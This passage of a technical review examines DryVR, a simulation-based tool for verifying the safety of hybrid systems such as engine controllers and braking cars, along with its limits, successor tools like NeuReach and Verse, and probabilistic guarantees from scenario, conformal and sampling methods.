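A graph without cycles describes a limited number of switches, but an engine may switch between normal and power mode thousands of times. The other rule, Theorem 4.4, covers such repetition. It applies to a graph whose last mode is the same as its first, so copies can be joined end to end. If every state in which the manoeuvre can end belongs to its starting set, then any number of repetitions reaches only states that a single one can reach. The proof is by induction, since each repetition starts from states that the first could have started from and so cannot reach anything new.

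Fan and colleagues applied this to the powertrain. The engine starts up, switches to normal mode after 5 to 10 seconds and to power mode 10 to 15 seconds later. It then repeats a loop, returning to normal mode after 5 to 10 seconds and to power mode after another 10 to 15. DryVR calculated that the air-fuel ratio is between 14.68 and 14.71 when the engine first enters power mode. Starting from those states, one loop brought the ratio back to between 14.69 and 14.70, inside the original range, and the other variables also stayed within their ranges. DryVR had already verified that startup plus one loop is safe, so the engine is safe for any number of loops. As a check, the group used DryVR to verify a longer sequence directly, and it was also safe.

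Startup happens only once, so this argument needs a slightly more general rule than Theorem 4.4. Fan and colleagues state that rule but omit its proof. Applying the theorem to the loop alone proves it, if the starting set is the set of states in which the system first enters power mode.

One wrong bound would invalidate the claim for an unlimited number of loops. If a run ends a loop outside the starting set, the next loop begins from a state that no reachtube covers, and the theorem no longer applies to the rest of the run. Even if only one loop in a thousand ended outside the set, independently of the others, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such failure in a thousand loops. Each loop lasts 15 to 25 seconds, so a thousand take between 4 and 7 hours.

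Such a failure would not necessarily make the engine unsafe. The range of the ratio shrank from 0.03 to 0.01 over one loop, which suggests the controller pulls it back towards a central value. The unlimited claim is therefore plausible for this engine, but the learned bounds do not prove it.

### What the model leaves out

Even with perfect bounds, Theorem 3.2 applies only to the system that the simulator and transition graph describe. Fan and colleagues assume that the simulator returns exact states, which no ordinary numerical solver does. They write that the guarantees are "not compromised if we use validated simulations instead", as the 2013 implementation did. Fan and Mitra name two software libraries, CAPD and VNODE-LP, that compute such simulations for many nonlinear systems.

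The reply is correct, but it helps little with a true black box, because these libraries need the equations that DryVR is meant to work without. Validated simulations also control only numerical error, so they would not show that a simulated car brakes better than the real one.

The model has no random disturbances. In the definition that Fan and colleagues use, the same starting state and mode always produce the same trajectory. With gusts of wind or sensor noise, two runs from the same state would diverge, and no K and γ would give a valid discrepancy function, because the initial distance between the runs is zero. A disturbance that stays constant during a run, such as the slope of the road, is easier to include because it can be an extra state variable with its own starting range.

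A "safe" answer covers only the mode switches in the graph. In the car scenarios, each vehicle has six modes: cruising, speeding up, gentle braking, hard braking, and changing lane to the left or right. Two cars have 36 combinations of modes and three cars have 216, but the overtaking graph has only 12 vertices. If B's driver brakes hard where the graph has no edge for it, the answer does not apply. Wider switching intervals allow for a driver who acts early or late, but not for one who makes a different manoeuvre. Each braking mode has a constant deceleration, so braking at any other rate requires another mode.

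The most restrictive assumption is that switches depend only on time. Many real controllers switch according to the system's state. For example, an automatic gearbox changes gear at certain speeds, and an emergency brake engages when an obstacle is too near. A user can replace such a condition with a time interval, but has to know in advance when the condition could be met. A wide interval also adds runs that never happen in reality, such as a car braking late even though the obstacle is close.

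Tools that work from equations can handle these switches directly. According to the course slides *Datadriven verification*, the algorithm labels a piece of reachtube "must" if it lies wholly inside the region where a condition holds and "may" if it only overlaps that region. A "may" piece can lead to a switch that appears only because the reachtube is larger than the true set of states, which Fan and colleagues call a spurious mode change. The algorithm has to follow "may" pieces before it can answer "safe", but it cannot rely on them to answer "unsafe".

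Fan and colleagues name "more general timed and hybrid automata models" of the switching logic as a direction for further work in their conclusion. In the later version of DryVR, each edge has a guard, a condition for switching, and can also have a reset, which changes the state when the switch happens. The guards in the manual's braking and thermostat examples still depend only on time.

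## Later uses, successor tools and other guarantees

### The expected speed of a rear-end collision

In their April 2017 overview, Fan and colleagues used DryVR to estimate the severity and frequency of collisions with automatic emergency braking, which a "safe" or "unsafe" answer doesn't include. According to figures they cite, more than a quarter of reported accidents are rear-end crashes, and about 85% of those happen on straight roads, so a model of cars in a single lane is suitable.

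In the two-car scenario, both cars start at 30 metres per second, and the rear car brakes somewhat harder than the front one. Fan and colleagues divided the gaps (40 to 50 metres) into 10 intervals and the reaction times (0.7 to 2.4 seconds) into 17, and ran DryVR on each of the 170 combinations. Where a collision was possible, DryVR calculated an upper bound on the relative speed at impact. The bound was 17.5 metres per second with the shortest gaps and the slowest reactions. Each run took 3 to 5 seconds on a laptop, or about 9 to 14 minutes for all 170.

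They then multiplied each cell's speed by the cell's probability and added the results. For example, they gave gaps of 41 to 42 metres a probability of 0.19 and reaction times of 1.0 to 1.1 seconds a probability of 0.139, so the cell combining the two has a probability of 0.026. The total was an expected impact speed of 2.86 metres per second, or about 10 kilometres per hour. The true average should be lower, because they used the worst-case speed for every cell.

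Fan and colleagues relate this figure to ISO 26262, the international standard that sorts a vehicle's control systems into risk levels. Risk there is, broadly, the severity of an accident times its probability, and the 2.86 has that form. It isn't enough to assign a risk level, because the standard also considers how often the situation arises and how easily a driver can avoid harm, and the study covers neither. The figure is also an average, so it could mean an impact at 17.5 metres per second in 16% of cases or one at 3 metres per second in 95% of them.

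The multiplication assumes that gap and reaction time are independent. They may not be, since a driver who follows closely may watch the car ahead more carefully, and a distracted driver may both drift closer and react late. Without independence, the probability of the cell in the example could be anywhere from 0 to 0.139, and that upper limit is more than five times the value in the study. The impact speeds do not depend on these probabilities, so a user with better data on drivers can recalculate the average without running DryVR again.

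A bad learned bound also affects the average less than it affects a proof. If DryVR wrongly marked the example cell as safe when the true impact speed was 17.5 metres per second, the average would be too low by less than 0.5.

Fan and colleagues also tested three cars, all travelling at 22 metres per second and braking at the same rate. For reaction times of 1.8 to 1.9 seconds, two such cars had needed a gap of more than 44 metres. With three, DryVR could prove safety only if the front gap exceeded 47 metres and the rear gap 49. Fan and colleagues conclude that the safe distance between any pair of cars increases with the length of the chain. But each car in the model brakes on its own schedule, so a third car behind the first two has no effect on them. The extra 3 metres in the front gap more likely come from the analysis, because the third car adds variables and another uncertain switching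 time, and both can widen the reachtubes.

### From DryVR 2.0 to Verse

The group held back the 2017 tool because its benchmarks needed Simulink. A public version soon followed, and the user manual for DryVR (2018), release 2.0, is dated 30 January 2018. *DryVR 2.0* (Qi, Fan and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the release's main addition, controller synthesis. The user supplies a simulator, a goal to reach and an unsafe set to avoid, and the tool looks for a transition graph that achieves both. It uses rapidly exploring random trees, a technique from robot motion planning. The tool repeatedly picks a random target and extends the nearest branch of a tree towards it, until some branch reaches the goal.

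The DryVR code repository also has a 2019 branch that uses symmetry to speed up reachtube calculations. A car on a straight road behaves the same way at the 100-metre mark as at the 200-metre mark, so the tool can shift an existing reachtube along the road instead of computing a new one. In their 2019 survey chapter, *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Complex Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fan and Mitra write that data-driven methods are often the only ones available for complex nonlinear systems. Their case studies include cars, engines and satellite control.

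DryVR learns a new bound for each starting set. *NeuReach* (Sun and Mitra, 2022) avoids this repetition by training a neural network on simulations. The trained network returns a reachtube for any starting set from a given family. Sun and Mitra suggest using it to monitor a system while it runs, when there is no time to learn a new bound.

Both tools need someone to describe how the system switches between modes. *Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a Python library of the same name that works this out from code. Each car or drone is an agent with its own decision logic, written as a Python function. The function might, for example, make a car change lane if another car is 6 to 8 metres ahead. A map determines which lane changes are possible, and a sensor model determines what information each agent has about the others.

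Switches in Verse can depend on the system's state, which removes the most restrictive assumption of the 2017 method. Verse extends the reachtube by one short time step, then checks which switching conditions the set of states overlaps. Each overlap starts a new branch, so the result is a tree of possible histories. If a car's sensor measures other cars' positions with an error of up to half a metre, Verse widens the range of those positions by that amount before it checks the conditions.

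Verse also stores results for reuse. Repeating a simulation of eight cars took 1.1 seconds instead of 12.2, but changing the starting states removed nearly all of the benefit. Agents in Verse influence each other only when they switch modes, so the tool cannot model a car that continuously adjusts its speed to the car in front.

### Speed and precision in Verse

Verse calls another program to calculate a reachtube within a mode. DryVR was still one of the choices in 2026, and NeuReach is another, so the two can be compared directly. Li, Braught and colleagues (2026), in *Verse*, ran both on the same laptop.

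| Scenario | DryVR: time | DryVR: states explored | NeuReach: time | NeuReach: states explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars, straight lanes | 3.8 s | 5 | 204 s | 5 |
| Two drones, straight corridors | 5.7 s | 5 | 161 s | 5 |
| Two drones, figure-of-eight course | 16.8 s | 8 | 413 s | 7 |
| Three cars, imported road network | 41.5 s | 7 | 2,003 s | 49 |

(The states here are the discrete ones Verse visits as it builds the tree.) DryVR was 25 to 54 times faster than NeuReach. NeuReach's times include training, and a single run doesn't benefit from reusing the trained network. On the road network, NeuReach's looser reachtubes overlapped more switching conditions, so Verse had to explore many more branches.

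Li and colleagues also compared Verse with CORA and JuliaReach, two tools that work from equations, on six standard benchmarks. On a nonlinear system with seven variables, Verse took 0.9 seconds, JuliaReach 13 and CORA 154, and Verse's final set was the smallest. The sizes are not quite comparable, because CORA and JuliaReach calculate sets that contain every trajectory, while DryVR's sets depend on learned bounds, for which the article gives no ε or δ. A learned reachtube can be smaller because it is more accurate or because it leaves out some trajectories.

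On a gearbox model, Verse's final set was 1,915 times as wide as the starting set, compared with 18 times for CORA and 2 for JuliaReach. Verse stores each set as a box, which loses any relationship between the variables. Every mode switch requires a new box, and the errors accumulate.

The same loss occurs in a line of braking vehicles. The true minimum gap is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres, however long the line. Verse guaranteed 11.1 metres for two vehicles, 7.7 for three and 4.3 for four, a drop of about 3.4 metres per extra vehicle. If that continued, its guarantee for five vehicles would be 0.8 metres, less than the 1 metre required for safety. JuliaReach guaranteed about 11.9 metres each time but took 21 to 42 times as long. These results make it more plausible that the analysis also caused the larger front gap in the three-car study of 2017.

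Another experiment in the 2026 article used a controller that reads the position of a simple moving object 100 times a second and adjusts the force on it. After one second, the reachtube was 1.2 times as wide as the starting set when the force could vary smoothly, and 3.5 times as wide when the force could change only in steps of 0.05. Li and colleagues treat the extra width as a loss of precision and write that soundness is unaffected. That is doubtful for a bound learned by DryVR, because no K and γ can hold for every pair of trajectories when the force changes so abruptly. The wider reachtube may still contain every trajectory, but the fitted bound does not prove that it does.

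### A model with an error band

DryVR's soundness theorem assumes that every learned bound is correct. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) object in *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* that DryVR therefore does not quantify safety when a bound is only mostly right. They add that it does not characterise how well trajectories satisfy the learned bound. This second criticism is a little unfair, since Proposition 3.1 attempts to do so, but their main objection is correct.

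Their alternative has no discrepancy function. It models an output of the system directly, such as the gap between two cars, in four steps:

1. Draw starting states and times at random, run the system from each starting state, and record the output at those times.
2. Choose a formula with adjustable coefficients, such as a polynomial.
3. Use a linear program to find the coefficients that allow the narrowest band around the formula to contain all the recorded values.
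4. Check whether the band touches the unsafe set.

The scenario bound then gives the number of samples, which for one trajectory are random times. A formula with 10 coefficients has 11 unknowns, counting the width of the band, so ε = δ = 0.01 requires 3,122 sampled times. With 99% confidence, the trajectory stays inside the band for at least 99% of the period. A claim about all starting states requires random starting states as well, and allows exceptions among them too.

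This answers the objection because a band that avoids the unsafe set comes with a stated risk of error. Like a holdout test, it can also cover a whole manoeuvre, including the mode switches. If the system behaves too irregularly for the formula, the band becomes wide and the user can see the problem, whereas DryVR's exponential fit can succeed even when no valid bound exists. The weakness is that the guarantee allows some time outside the band. In a 10-second run, 1% of the period is a tenth of a second, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres. The holdout method is stricter because it counts a run as a failure if it leaves the band at any sampled time.

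### Calibrating a reachtube on new runs

A third way to get such a guarantee is conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of an existing reachtube. The user runs new simulations, scores each by how far it strays from the predicted path, and sets the width so that only a chosen fraction of the scores exceed it.

The usual guarantee holds only on average over many repetitions of the procedure. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate that with 100 runs and a target of 95%, coverage falls short of the target in 43.6% of repetitions. They use a stricter guarantee that also includes a confidence level. Guaranteeing 95% coverage with 95% confidence requires at least 59 runs, and with exactly 59, the reachtube must be wide enough to contain all of them.

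The number 59 is the smallest k for which 0.95^k is at most 0.05. This condition is enough here because the calibration adjusts only one number. DryVR's users could keep the slope γ from the training traces, run 59 new simulations from random points in the starting ball, and raise K until the bound holds between the central trace and each new one. With 95% confidence, the reachtube would then contain at least 95% of trajectories at all the sampled times.

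Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) show in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* that, with matching settings, conformal prediction produces exactly the same reachable set as a form of scenario optimisation that discards the most extreme samples. The holdout method gives a slightly tighter upper bound on the failure rate if the user first counts the failures. With 1,500 test runs of a chaotic oscillator, its bound was 2.3%, compared with 2.8% for conformal prediction. They generally recommend the holdout method for checking an existing set, and scenario optimisation for fitting and certifying a set in one step.

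All three methods assume that the samples are independent and come from the distribution the system will face in use. Huang and colleagues point out that engineers often collect data before they have designed the final controller. The new controller may then push the system to states that are rare in the data, for instance by running the actuators at their limits. They therefore calibrate the prediction error of a fitted model, which changes less when the controller changes. In their experiments, average coverage stayed above 99% after such changes, while sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage. This approach depends on how well a linear model, or several local ones, can predict the system.

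### A small probability can be far away

A reachtube that misses only 1% of trajectories can still miss a region far from everything it contains. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many samples are needed to rule this out. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true reachable sets, which is the furthest that any point in either set lies from the other set. If the error is at most r, the estimate misses no region more than r away from it and extends no more than r beyond the true set.

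A small missing probability implies a small distance only if every part of the reachable set is likely enough to receive a sample. Liu and colleagues guarantee this with three assumptions: the starting set has no thin spikes, the sampling neglects no part of it, and the equations have a Lipschitz constant L. If every point in the starting set is within re^(−LT) of a sample, the Lipschitz bound implies that every point in the final set is within r of a sampled trajectory's endpoint. For a system with n variables and a starting set with the volume of a ball of radius R, the number of samples needed grows as (e^(LT)R/r)^n.

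They prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case. If the number of samples is below

(e^(LT)R/r)^n × ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(n+1),

then for every method of estimation there is some system on which the error exceeds r with probability greater than δ. Take n = 4, LT = 1, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.05, so that distances can grow by a factor of 2.7 and the permitted error is a tenth of the starting radius. The formula gives about 39,000 samples. With eight variables it gives 1.3 billion. These are minimum numbers. Their theorem on how many samples are sufficient requires 3.4 billion for the four-variable case, even with uniform sampling, and covers only the risk of missing a region.

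Experiments with simulated robot arms showed the same trend. Going by the slopes Liu and colleagues report, halving the error took about 12 times as many samples with four variables and 65 times as many with eight. Choosing the starting states adaptively reduced these factors to about 7 and 23.

The lower bound does not apply directly to DryVR. It concerns methods that use only the end states of randomly chosen runs, while DryVR records whole traces, is given the starting set and chooses where to put its balls. The bound is also a worst-case result. The proof uses two starting sets, each a ball with a hole in it, and a method fails if it cannot locate the hole. Filling in the hole would count as an error of more than r, but it would do no harm in a safety proof, since it only makes the reachtube larger.

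DryVR instead uses a learned growth rate to fill the space between simulations. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues discuss DryVR among methods that widen sampled trajectories this way, and warn that growth rates estimated from samples are generally not guaranteed to be upper bounds. Even with a correct rate, the number of balls needed to cover the starting set still grows exponentially with n. In the four-variable example, a margin of r requires at least 546,000 balls if distances grow by a factor of 2.7, and at least 10,000 if trajectories stay the same distance apart.
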